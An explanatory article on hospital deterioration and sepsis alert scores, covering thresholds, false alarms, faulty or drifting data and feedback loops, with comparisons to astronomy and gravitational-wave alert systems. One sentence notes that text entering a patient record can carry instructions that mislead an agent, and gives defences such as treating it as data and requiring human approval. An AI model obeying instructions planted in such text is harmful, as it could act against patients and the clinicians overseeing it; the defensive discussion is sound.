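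Edelson and colleagues defined deterioration as a move from a ward to intensive care or a death on the ward. eCART, a machine-learning model that uses dozens of measurements and their trends, had the highest AUROC of the six scores, at 0.895. NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829, its revised version NEWS2 had 0.831, and the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI) had 0.808. The EDI is the most widely available of the AI scores, and Epic supplies record software to hospitals with about half of American beds. The table gives results at the stricter of the two thresholds that Edelson and colleagues chose for each score.

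| Score and threshold | AUROC | Stays flagged | Deteriorating patients caught | Flagged stays with a deterioration | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART, 97 | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 27% | 11 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 22% | 8 hours |
| EDI, 54 | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 24% | 1 hour |

NEWS and the EDI differ by only 0.021 in AUROC, but the EDI missed 2,271 more deteriorating patients and flagged 13,495 fewer stays. At the lower thresholds, eCART caught almost as many deteriorating patients as NEWS while flagging 41,540 fewer stays. Edelson and colleagues suggest that trends help eCART avoid repeated false alarms caused by long-standing but stable conditions, such as kidney failure.

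A hospital choosing a score therefore needs to know its precision at the threshold the hospital will use, the number of alerts per patient-day, and the lead time. Each needs a clear definition. For example, the EDI's precision is slightly higher than that of NEWS when measured per stay (24% against 22%), but lower when measured per observation (14.5% against 19.1%). Similarly, the number of alerts per patient-day can't be worked out from the number of stays flagged, because one flagged patient may trigger one page or thirty.

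When calculating lead times, Edelson and colleagues counted a missed deterioration as zero hours of warning, so the EDI's median of one hour partly reflects the 46% of patients it missed. A NEWS of 5 gave a median of 31 hours, and more than 110 hours in a quarter of cases, but a flag raised four days before a patient deteriorated may have been unrelated to the deterioration. Indiscriminate flagging can also lengthen lead times, since a score that flagged everyone on admission would have the longest lead time possible.

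### How far to trust the comparison

Two of the researchers, Edelson and Churpek, receive royalties from a patent on eCART, and Edelson owns part of AgileMD, a company in the same business. The researchers calculated the eCART and NEWS scores afterwards from the records, while the EDI's scores came from live use and were subject to the faults of a working system. A hospital should therefore expect eCART to do somewhat worse in live use than it did in the study.

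The ranking of NEWS above the EDI is less certain than it looks in the table. Edelson and colleagues cite three earlier studies, from the University of Minnesota, the University of Michigan and Vanderbilt University, in which the EDI was less accurate than at Yale but, in two of them, still appeared more accurate than NEWS. The studies defined deterioration differently, and they counted every observation, while Edelson and colleagues drew one at random from each stay. Counting every observation lowers the AUROC of all the scores, so figures from different studies can't be compared directly.

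Epic's other well-known warning tool, for sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection), did much worse in an outside test that Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63. At the threshold they tested, it flagged 18% of stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an earlier version, but they are still a good reason for a hospital to test a vendor's score on its own patients before turning on the alerts.

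### Setting a threshold from costs

No threshold is right for every hospital, because lowering it exchanges missed deteriorations for false alarms. The choice depends on how bad each is. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is deteriorating, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent costs *p* × *M* on average, and sending an alert costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. An alert is worth sending when

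*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the agent should send an alert whenever the probability of deterioration exceeds 5%. A NEWS of 5 or an eCART of 94 is not a probability, so the hospital first has to find out how often its own patients with that score deteriorate.

The rule applies to the least convincing alert that the agent sends, which can be worse than the average suggests. At the lower eCART threshold of 94, there were about four false flags for each deteriorating patient caught, which many hospitals might accept. But lowering the threshold from 97 to 94 caught 1,278 more deteriorating patients and flagged 25,801 more who did not deteriorate, about 20 for each extra catch. That change is worthwhile only if the hospital considers a miss at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. By the same method, a hospital that switched from the EDI at 54 to NEWS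 at 7 would gain one more catch for every five extra false flags, which looks worthwhile if the Yale figures hold there.

Repeated checks reduce the harm of withholding an alert. If the agent sends nothing at 20:00, it can still send an alert at 20:15, so the only risk is a 15-minute delay. Suppose that this delay would lose a tenth of the benefit of an early warning, and that the next reading would show for certain whether an alert was needed. The harm of waiting is then a tenth of *M*, and the threshold for sending an alert immediately rises from 5% to about 34%. For a patient who might be bleeding fast, the delay could lose much more than a tenth of the benefit, so the threshold should be lower than 34%.

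The harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm are both hard to measure. A miss does only as much harm as the alert would have prevented, which is none if the nurse already knows that the patient is getting worse. Edelson and colleagues could not tell how many of the deteriorations the staff already knew about. Each false alarm probably does more harm than the last, since it takes up time and makes staff less likely to believe the next alert. A hospital can still use its present threshold to calculate how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for the alerts to be worthwhile. In the example of 400 patients, there are 12 false alarms for each correct alert, so the alerts do more good than harm only if a miss is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

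Bom, Mahabal and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about astronomical alerts in *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy*. They object to judging software by accuracy or AUROC on each alert, because some mistakes do far more harm than others. If a new point of light has a 60% chance of being a common type of supernova, astronomers need more than that probability to decide whether to point a large telescope at it tonight. They can never recover the first colours of a rare explosion if they miss them, but they lose little by observing a common one late. The article proposes that AI agents estimate what astronomers would learn from each possible observation, or from waiting, while people set the goals and limits, but it reports no experiment.

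### Ten million alerts a night

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile uses the word "alert" more loosely than a hospital does. After each exposure, its software subtracts an earlier image of the same patch of sky and issues an alert for every change it detects. *Alertissimo* (Vujčić, Srećković and Babarogić, 2026) reports that a change qualifies if it is more than five times the expected noise, whether the source has brightened or faded. Random noise exceeds that threshold about once in 1.7 million tests. The camera has 3.2 billion pixels, so noise alone could exceed it about 1,800 times per image if every pixel were a separate test. The true number is lower because each star's light spreads over several pixels and errors in neighbouring pixels are correlated.

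*The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of 10 million alerts a night, each within two minutes of the shutter closing. Rubin Observatory put the eventual maximum at seven million when it released its first 800,000 public alerts, from the night of 24 February 2026. The software can find changes only where it has an earlier image to subtract, and Blum (2026) described plans in May to add more of these images and raise the number of alerts about tenfold. The ten-year survey officially began on 30 June, as UW News reported in *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026). A cooling fault closed the telescope for eleven nights in November, according to Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026).

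The observatory sends its alerts to seven official brokers, which are software systems run by separate research teams. The brokers classify alerts, compare them with catalogues of known objects and pass on the ones each astronomer has asked for. The volume alone is hard to handle. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) reports that Kowalski, a system for an earlier survey, reaches its limit at about a million alerts a night.

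Many alerts are artefacts of the image subtraction. *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine-learning classifiers separate real changes from artefacts with more than 99% accuracy. But even a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 mistakes on a night with 10 million alerts. Astronomers therefore apply further filters, which might reject blurred images or anything at the position of a known star. Vujčić and colleagues are building a tool that combines brokers, and one of their examples requires three out of four to agree before an object counts as confirmed. This should remove some errors, but not as many as it would if the brokers were independent, because they all start from the same images.

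### From a million alerts to one telescope

In February 2026, astronomers tested the whole chain on live Rubin alerts. *GOATS* (Soraisam, Avner and colleagues, 2026) describes two nights on which Rubin produced about one million and then two million alerts. The broker ANTARES ran two filters, one for objects that had become active within the past 30 days and one for objects whose light was turning bluer. To pass, an alert also needed a score above 0.9 from the classifier that detects artefacts, and it had to look like a point of light where the earlier image showed nothing. If all the detections fell within two hours, the object's brightness had to have changed substantially, which helps to exclude uncatalogued asteroids.

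ANTARES posted the surviving alerts to a chat channel, where astronomers judged them by brightness and by which telescopes could see them. They picked their first target within seven minutes of its alert. They sent the request to Gemini, a pair of large telescopes in Hawaii and Chile, within 21 minutes, and had sent requests to all the participating telescopes within 34. Sending a request took only seconds, and the astronomers spent the rest of the time looking at other candidates. Without that delay, Gemini would have received its request within eight minutes. The target turned out to be a supernova, an exploding star.

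Over the two nights they followed up 18 alerts from 16 objects, about one alert in 170,000. They also cancelled one observation when a brighter target appeared. The demonstration showed that the software and telescopes could work together quickly, but it did not measure recall, which would require searching the three million alerts for interesting objects that the filters had rejected.

Software for the Zwicky Transient Facility, an earlier and smaller survey, can find bright supernovae, request a spectrum (the light split into its colours) from a robotic telescope and publish the classification without human action. Rehemtulla and colleagues count more than 200 supernovae of one common type handled this way. This is the third step of authority, acting within preset limits, and it works partly because the task is narrow and the telescope small. The researchers say that precision must come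 first in automated follow-up because telescope time is scarce.

Rubin also interrupts its survey to respond to alerts from other observatories, and it limits the time lost to false ones by capping the total time for these interruptions. MacBride, Jones and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations* that the cap is 3% of the survey's time, or about 11 nights a year. Software checks each incoming alert against criteria that the scientific community has agreed on, and someone is on duty around the clock to decide on triggers. An advisory committee can approve an exception for an unusual event that doesn't meet the criteria.

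### A false-alarm rate on every alert

Some of those outside alerts come from LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA, detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan. These detectors measure gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the collision of two black holes. Several search programs compare the incoming data with a bank of predicted signals. Each candidate signal has a false-alarm rate, an estimate of how often noise alone would produce one at least as convincing. The rate is per day or per year, so it already accounts for continuous checking.

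In the observing run that began in May 2023, the detectors' software automatically published any candidate with a false-alarm rate below two per day. A stricter threshold marked a candidate as significant and brought in human reviewers. According to *PyCBC Live Search for Compact Binary Mergers* (2026), the scientists set this threshold so that all the searches for colliding objects together would produce one significant false alarm a month. Each search adds its own false alarms to the total, so if seven were running, each was allowed only one every seven months.

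The results were close to the target. *GWTC-4.0* (2025) reports that the scientists retracted 11 of 93 significant alerts in the first part of the run, which lasted about eight months. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports nine retractions out of 114 in the second part, which lasted nearly ten months. Overall, they retracted about 10% of the alerts, or slightly more than one a month. Retractions don't capture every error. Five more alerts from the first part were not retracted at the time but missed a stricter threshold in a later analysis, though three of these are still more likely to be real than not.

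Of the 20 retracted alerts, seven came from searches meant to give warning before a collision is complete. Only one search program had rated each of the other 13 as significant. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (2026) traces three of the later retractions partly to stray light inside a detector and one to disturbances in its surroundings.

On 8 July 2023, a search detected what looked like two merging black holes, with a false-alarm rate of about one in five months. A second program, which examines images of the signal, classified it as a common type of detector noise with a probability of 97.8%. Scientists withdrew the alert only about 40 minutes after the first detection, according to *GSpyNetTree-O4* (2026), but a telescope that responded as quickly as Gemini did in February would already have received its request.

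The less convincing candidates are nearly all noise. By July 2024 there had been more than 2,000, and *Limits on the Ejecta Mass During the Search for Kilonovae* (2025) reports that none had been confirmed. Publishing them can still make sense, because some users can check them with little effort. IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, records continuously, so its scientists only have to search existing data for a match. *IceCube Real-time Searches for High-energy Neutrinos Coincident with LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA Gravitational-Wave Alerts* (2026) covers 945 of these weak candidates and 85 significant ones. A team that has to move a telescope would reasonably ignore the weak ones. When candidates are published with their false-alarm rates, each team can choose a threshold based on how much effort a check takes.

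### What hospitals could borrow

A hospital could report a false-alarm rate with each alert. Knowing that a stable patient on the ward reaches a risk score of 97 about twice a day, or about once a month, would help a nurse more than the score alone. The hospital could estimate this rate by running the agent on past records and counting its alerts about patients who stayed well. The estimate would be rougher than the physicists', because some of those patients may have stayed well thanks to treatment. The rate would also differ between a surgical ward and a cancer ward.

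Correcting for several searches may be even more useful. A hospital might run separate tools for sepsis, kidney injury, falls and general deterioration, each with a threshold that seems reasonable by itself, but the same nurse receives all the alerts. If a ward can tolerate two false alarms a day and has four tools, each tool should produce no more than one every two days, and adding a tool should lower the limits for the others. The limits needn't be equal, since missing sepsis is usually worse than missing a mild kidney problem.

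Weak alerts could go to someone who can check them with little effort, such as a nurse who reviews a list of records twice a shift, while only strong alerts set off a phone. Mount Sinai's daily visits to the 15 patients with the highest scores already work like Rubin's 3% budget, because the workload stays the same however high the scores are. But on a day when 20 patients need a visit, a fixed budget of 15 leaves at least five without one.

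Retracting an alert would take more care in a hospital than in astronomy. If an agent sends an alert about low blood pressure and a repeat reading shows that the cuff was loose, it could withdraw the alert and give the reason, which would save the nurse a trip and record what went wrong. But if it wrongly withdraws an alert about a patient who is bleeding, the nurse may stop looking, whereas astronomers can go back to a wrongly retracted signal months later because the data are still there. A hospital could reasonably let the agent add the new reading to the alert but leave it to the nurse or doctor to close it.

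## When the incoming data are missing, late or different

A loose cuff that sets off a false alarm at least brings a nurse to the bedside, where the fault is easy to find, but a cuff that stops sending readings sets off no alarm. Suppose the cuff on the woman in the surgical ward had lost its wireless connection at 18:30. At 20:00, when her true pressure was 69, the newest reading in her record would still be the 80 from 18:00, so the agent would send no alert, and the nurse could not tell from the phone whether she was well.

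*Why digital health fails silently*, an analysis of the risks of health software, reports that staff often discover such faults indirectly, through an unexpected outcome or a mismatch between two systems. An agent that can only alert or stay silent can't report a fault. It needs a third output to report that it can't currently assess the patient, and checks on the data to trigger that output.

### A disconnected sensor

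When a sensor comes loose, the data an agent receives depend on how the software fills gaps. Many prediction models need a number for every hour, even when nobody took a measurement. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025), in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, tested models that estimate the risk of death in intensive care. For the neural networks, the software replaced each missing value with the patient's latest reading or, if there was none, with a normal value. Either substitute makes a disconnected patient look stable. The neural networks also received a marker that separated real values from filled ones, but the marker helps only if the training records show what a gap means. In old records, a gap often means that staff saw no need to measure.

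An LLM agent can make the same mistake if a summary gives it the latest blood pressure without the time it was measured. The simplest check is the age of each reading. If a cuff measures every hour and the latest value is two hours old, the agent should report the gap and stop treating the old value as current. Some faulty sensors keep sending the same number, so software should also flag a heart rate that doesn't vary at all for an hour.

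If the agent's server stops, a separate program has to notify technical staff. The agent can send this program a signal after every round of checks, and the program can notify staff when a signal doesn't arrive. A hospital can test the whole chain, from incoming data to alert, with a fictional patient in the live system. The patient's recorded blood pressure drops every morning, which should trigger an alert on a test phone.

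### Results that arrive late

A blood result has at least two timestamps, one for when the nurse took the sample and one for when the result reached the record. Suppose the nurse took the woman's latest sample at 17:00, before the bleeding began, and the result arrives at 20:10. If the software dates the result 20:10, a normal haemoglobin will seem to rule out bleeding. Dating it 17:00 avoids that error, but an agent that requests only data dated after its last check, at 20:00, will never receive the result. The software should therefore store both times, search by arrival time and interpret the result by sample time.

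People miss late or scattered results too. *Dampening and Amplifying Clinical Uncertainty* classifies 61 information failures in children's cancer care. In 29 of them, an important result was in a hospital system but not available where and when staff made the decision. Seven of the 29 involved an invasive procedure on a child with abnormal clotting. An agent connected to only one of a hospital's systems could miss the same results.

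Scientific instruments have similar problems. Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, report that Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, uses at least five methods of time-stamping. They want every time stamp to specify whether it marks the start, middle or end of a measurement, and how uncertain it is. The precision needed depends on the decision. An operator watching the fluid level in a cooling tank can ignore an error of a minute, but an error of 12 hours might lead them to refill it sooner than necessary.

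### A changed unit or code

Some laboratories report haemoglobin in grams per decilitre and others in grams per litre, which makes the number ten times as large. If an agent alerts below 8 grams per decilitre and the laboratory switches to grams per litre, a dangerously low 7 arrives as 70 and the agent raises no alert. The opposite switch would set off alerts for nearly every patient, so staff would notice it within minutes.

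A changed code can be harder to spot than a changed unit. If a new analyser reports haemoglobin under a different code, an agent that searches for the old code finds nothing, just as it would if no doctor had ordered the test. Software can catch a changed unit by rejecting unexpected units and physically impossible values. To catch a changed code, it can count the results under each code every day and flag a sharp drop, such as from 300 to zero.

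Miceli and colleagues propose a more general check, called parameter hashing. Software computes a short fingerprint from settings such as an instrument's calibration. If any setting changes, the fingerprint changes too, so users can see that two readings may not be comparable.

Rules like these catch only the errors that someone anticipated. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the logs of agents working on simulated hospital records. A rule-based checker caught every case in which the agent had used the wrong patient's number, but only 30% of swapped units. It caught none of the wrong codes, which were valid codes for a different test, drug or referral, because its rules covered matters such as identity and dose but not codes. Six LLMs that reviewed the same logs caught an average of 98% of the wrong patient numbers, 99% of the swapped units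 and 95% of the wrong codes.

The LLM reviewers also raised false alarms. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of logs contained an error, only a quarter of the best reviewer's warnings would be correct. The results help match checks to types of error, but they don't predict how many faults in incoming data a hospital would catch, because the planted errors were in the agents' own searches, orders and entries.

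### The wrong patient's record

An agent that receives another patient's data can reason perfectly and still send an alert about the wrong person or fail to send one about the right person. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* describes a test for such errors in which agents copied diagnosis codes from the headers of real emergency visits into patient records. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review, Klang and colleagues found that agents coded visits accurately but wrote the codes into the wrong patients' records. A one-digit change in a record number went unnoticed in nearly all cases.

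Software can catch that error without AI. Some numbering systems, including the one used by England's National Health Service, add a check digit calculated from the other digits, so a single wrong digit makes the number invalid. Software can also compare the name and date of birth with a central index. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* summarises an American guide that recommends such an index.

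A lookup that returns too little can also mislead an agent. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a test on simulated shop accounts in which two customers matched the same search. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first and hid the other, agents changed the wrong account and leaked its data. Showing every match reduced both errors.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns the remedy into fixed rules for clinical agents. If a search matches several patients, the agent may only keep searching until one patient remains. Before writing to a record, it must also restate the patient's name and date of birth for the user to confirm. A monitoring agent has no user waiting at 03:00, so it would have to include those details in the alert for the nurse to check at the bedside.

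*MedToolFault and MedGuard* (Zhan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents cope with several of these faults. The agents worked on simulated hospital records while the software returned outdated readings, another patient's results or conflicting values, or failed to respond. Agents using eight small open models failed in 32% to 68% of the tests with faults, on tasks they could complete when there were no faults.

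MedGuard is a layer of ordinary software between the agent and the records. It checks which patient each result belongs to and fetches the correct record if there is a mismatch. For comparison, the researchers gave some agents a written checklist of such checks to make themselves. The table shows how often three of the models completed a task correctly, without a forbidden change to a record, when a fault was introduced.

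| Model | No help | Written checklist | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

The checklist helped only one of the three models. Similarly, in ICUGuardian, written instructions about repeat alerts worked less well than a fixed rule. A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did not clearly do better with MedGuard than with the checklist. Larger models would probably make fewer errors, but the checks add little overhead and don't rely on the model to run them.

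MedGuard also caused some failures. In one set of tasks, it replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed. Qwen3.5 then kept repeating invalid requests, and its successes fell from 481 to 297 out of 732. A check should therefore return an error message that specifies the problem.

Delays also caused MedGuard to fail. All four models tested failed all 60 tasks when a saved entry took a moment to become visible. An agent that gets no confirmation of an alert has a similar problem, because it can't tell whether the nurse received the alert. Resending it may produce a duplicate, but giving up may leave the nurse uninformed.

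Identity checks can't detect every mix-up. If a patient moves to another bed and the monitor stays behind, the next patient's heart rate may enter the first patient's record under a valid patient number. Software can look for this error by comparing the monitor's location with the hospital's record of bed moves.

Text that enters a record, such as a patient's message or an outside letter, can also contain instructions that mislead an agent. The usual safeguards are to treat such text only as data, limit what the agent can do, and require a person to approve important actions.

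### A new kind of patient

Complete, timely and correctly labelled data can still mislead an agent if the patients differ from those in its training records. For example, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that Epic's sepsis model generated in early 2020, before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between the third week before that case and the fourth week of the outbreak, the share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

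Part of the increase in the share was harmless, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left sicker patients on the wards. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the same 953 alerts would have equalled 14% of the remaining patients. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day. Wong and colleagues did not assess whether these were correct, and many of the new patients were seriously ill. But hospitals had designed their response to sepsis mainly around bacterial infections, so even an accurate alert could prompt the wrong treatment. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

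A model may also fail to react to an unfamiliar patient. Pias and colleagues took the records of healthy-looking intensive care patients and changed one vital sign, such as the breathing rate, to a critical level. Three models classified only 22% to 38% of these cases as high-risk. The models also missed 66% of simulated injuries, defined by scores on a consciousness scale. One model estimated a 58% risk of death for a simulated patient who opened their eyes and spoke normally but moved abnormally in response to pain. When the patient did not move at all, which is worse, the estimated risk fell to 1%.

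According to the researchers, the models never learned what extreme values meant because such values were rare in the training data. The test was severe, because few real patients have one critical vital sign for many hours while everything else stays normal, and some of those who do would survive. The models were also research models, not the commercial scores that hospitals use. But a monitoring agent should respond to a patient who has almost stopped breathing. A hospital can keep fixed alarms for extreme values alongside the agent, and test the agent on invented cases of plainly critical patients before every update.

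### Detecting drift with a running sum

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what they mean, that makes a once accurate system less accurate. It can be slow enough that no single day looks unusual. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects it by adding up small daily deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

Here xₜ is how many standard deviations today's count is above its usual average. The constant k allows for ordinary variation. The sum never falls below zero, so earlier days with low counts can't offset a later rise.

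Suppose a hospital's agent usually sends 42 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of 7. The hospital sets k = 0.5 and h = 5. After a software update, the counts drift upwards.

| Day | Alerts | xₜ | Sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 1.43 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 49 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 56 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| 5 | 47 | 0.71 | 3.14 |
| 6 | 54 | 1.71 | 4.36 |
| 7 | 51 | 1.29 | 5.14 (alarm) |

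No day was more than two standard deviations above average, so a rule that flags single extreme days would probably have missed the change. Lowering h triggers the alarm sooner but causes more false alarms. The next table gives averages for normally distributed counts that don't depend on the previous day's count.

| Rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation |
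|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | About 120 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | About 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | About 930 | 10 |
| One day more than three standard deviations above average | About 740 | 44 |

Real counts are less regular. Wards are quieter at weekends, for example, so the hospital should compare Sundays with other Sundays. It also needs a second sum to detect falling counts, because a feed that stops reduces the number of alerts. The second sum would probably still miss the loss of one ward out of 16, which would lower the daily total by only about 0.4 standard deviations, less than the allowance k. Counting the readings from each ward would reveal the loss much sooner.

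The measure a hospital tracks also affects how soon the alarm goes off. If the hospitals in the sepsis study had run this CUSUM on their pooled weekly figures, with the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case as the baseline, the number of alerts would have set off an alarm in the fourth week of the outbreak, about when Michigan's nurses were complaining. The share of patients with an alert would have set it off a week earlier, because the falling number of patients held down the total number of alerts. Neither alarm would have shown whether the model was wrong or the patients were sicker.

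### Checks that need no outcomes

To find out whether an agent has become less accurate, a hospital has to learn which patients deteriorated. For a 12-hour prediction, that takes at least 12 hours. It can take weeks if the outcome is death within 30 days or if a doctor has to review the records. There are also few outcomes to learn from, since the hospital of 400 patients in the earlier example has only four deteriorations a day, or 56 in two weeks. The agent's own alerts may also change what happens to those patients.

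Incoming readings are available immediately and in much larger numbers than outcomes. Miceli and colleagues recommend scripts that compare a model's live inputs and predictions with the data used to build it, which can be done without outcomes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare two sets of readings. For every possible value, software calculates the share of readings at or below it in each set, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of heart rates in the training data were 75 or lower but only 18% are now, the difference at that value is 12 percentage points. A switch from grams per decilitre to grams per litre would multiply every reading by ten and produce a difference of nearly 100 percentage points.

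With thousands of readings, the test can detect differences too small to matter, so the hospital should set a minimum difference that triggers an alarm. The method also can't detect a change in what the readings mean. If a new treatment makes a pattern of readings less dangerous, the readings may look the same while the risk estimates become too high. Miceli and colleagues recommend their scripts but don't report testing them.

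Few research agents have such a check. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical LLM agents published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that about 98% had not implemented drift detection. Many of those agents answered questions or took part in simulations, where drift matters less than for an agent that runs for months.

### Particle detectors and doubtful data

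Particle physicists have long had to decide which data to trust. The large detectors at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, have around 100 million readout channels each, and some are faulty at any given time. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, 2026) describes how staff on shift inspect hundreds of histograms (charts of how often each value occurs) per run and certify the data as good or bad. An undetected fault can bias a whole analysis, but discarding good data makes rare particles harder to find.

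During data-taking, the physicists look at new histograms every few minutes, because a fault caught early damages less data. After the run, they have time to examine larger samples and exclude bad data that the first check missed. Software helps by comparing each histogram with reference histograms from good runs, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Anzalone also reports an experiment by Jullian Parra and colleagues, whose system classifies histograms and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. On past data from LHCb, one of the CERN detectors, it correctly classified 91% of the good cases and 75% of the bad ones, judged by staff labels that may contain errors. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 periods of data are bad. At those rates, the software would remove 30 of the bad periods, but it would also discard about 86 good ones. The share of bad periods in the remaining data would fall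 from 4% to about 1%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the analysis, because a precise measurement may need the cleaner data, while a search for a very rare event may need the larger sample.

At ALICE, another CERN detector, software called AliceBandit monitors electric currents in one part of the instrument. If a channel's current exceeds a safety limit, the channel switches off and the experiment loses data. AliceBandit can't read every channel all the time, so it concentrates on those that recently behaved unusually. It also reads any channel it hasn't checked for a set number of rounds. In tests on real data, it detected deviations hours before a channel switched off, early enough for an operator to act. A hospital agent could also set a limit on how long it goes without reassessing a patient, even one whose data show nothing unusual.

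Doubtful data are harder to handle in a hospital than at a detector. An agent that discards every unusual reading as a sensor fault will discard the first sign of a bleed, and checking again after the shift would be too late for the patient. It is safer for the agent to keep the reading, mark it as doubtful and ask for another measurement straight away.

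## Testing an agent whose alerts change what happens next

Even with sound data, a hospital can't judge an agent by counting how many of its warnings came true, because staff who respond well to a warning prevent the event that would have confirmed it.

Suppose an agent flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without extra care, and the staff save 20 of the 40. The agent's true precision is 40%, but its measured precision is 20%, because only 20 of the flagged patients died. The records would look the same for an agent that flagged 100 patients of whom only 20 were in danger, and whose alerts saved nobody. If the first agent also missed ten patients in danger, all of whom died, its true recall is 80% (40 of the 50 in danger), but its measured recall is 67% (20 of the 30 who died).

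Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a model whose true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients who received treatment by 16 percentage points, measured recall was about 40% below its true value and measured precision about 65% below. The agent appears less accurate as the response to its alerts becomes more effective. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that clinicians may therefore lose trust in a useful model and stop using it.

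Ansari and colleagues propose counting prevented events as correct predictions when calculating precision. Suppose that 50 of the 100 flagged patients received a treatment only because of the alert, and that the treatment lowers the risk of death in such patients by 40 percentage points. The alerts then prevented about 20 deaths. Adding these to the 20 deaths that still occurred gives a corrected precision of (20 + 20) / 100, or 40%. However, the treatment's effect on those particular patients is hard to know. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or stay, whereas a monitoring agent makes dozens.

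The share of unflagged patients who stay well needs no correction if the agent affects care only through its alerts. That condition can fail on a real ward, where a nurse who trusts the agent may visit a patient less often because no alert has come.

### When the agent copies the doctors

A model can also look better than it is. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 14:00 and orders a blood culture. The model's risk estimate jumps at 14:20 because of the order, and at 17:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against those criteria, the model gave 2 hours and 40 minutes of warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis before the estimate rose.

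In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored Epic's sepsis model three times on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They excluded more of the later predictions each time to measure how much those predictions affected the model's score. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians already suspected sepsis.

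| Predictions counted | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so random flags would have a precision of about 5%. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Excluding predictions made after a blood culture order lowered the AUROC the most, to 0.53, and doctors often order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input.

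Some of the drop occurs simply because early predictions have less data behind them. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Lactate tests can also be routine, so the strictest evaluation probably excluded some predictions made before clinicians had any real suspicion.

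The formal criteria for sepsis are a poor prediction target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. A model that predicted the formal onset six hours ahead would still alert an hour after the average clinician would have started antibiotics.

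ICUGuardian's replay test partly avoids this problem, because an alert about a treatment counted only if it came before the treatment began. But by then the patient's record could include results of tests that doctors had ordered because they were already worried.

### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

Alerts usually bring a patient more care, but a forecast can also lead to less, which may help cause the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on old records estimates a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, its estimate falls to 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved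 enough to save some of these patients, but the developers couldn't learn this from the records because none of the patients received it.

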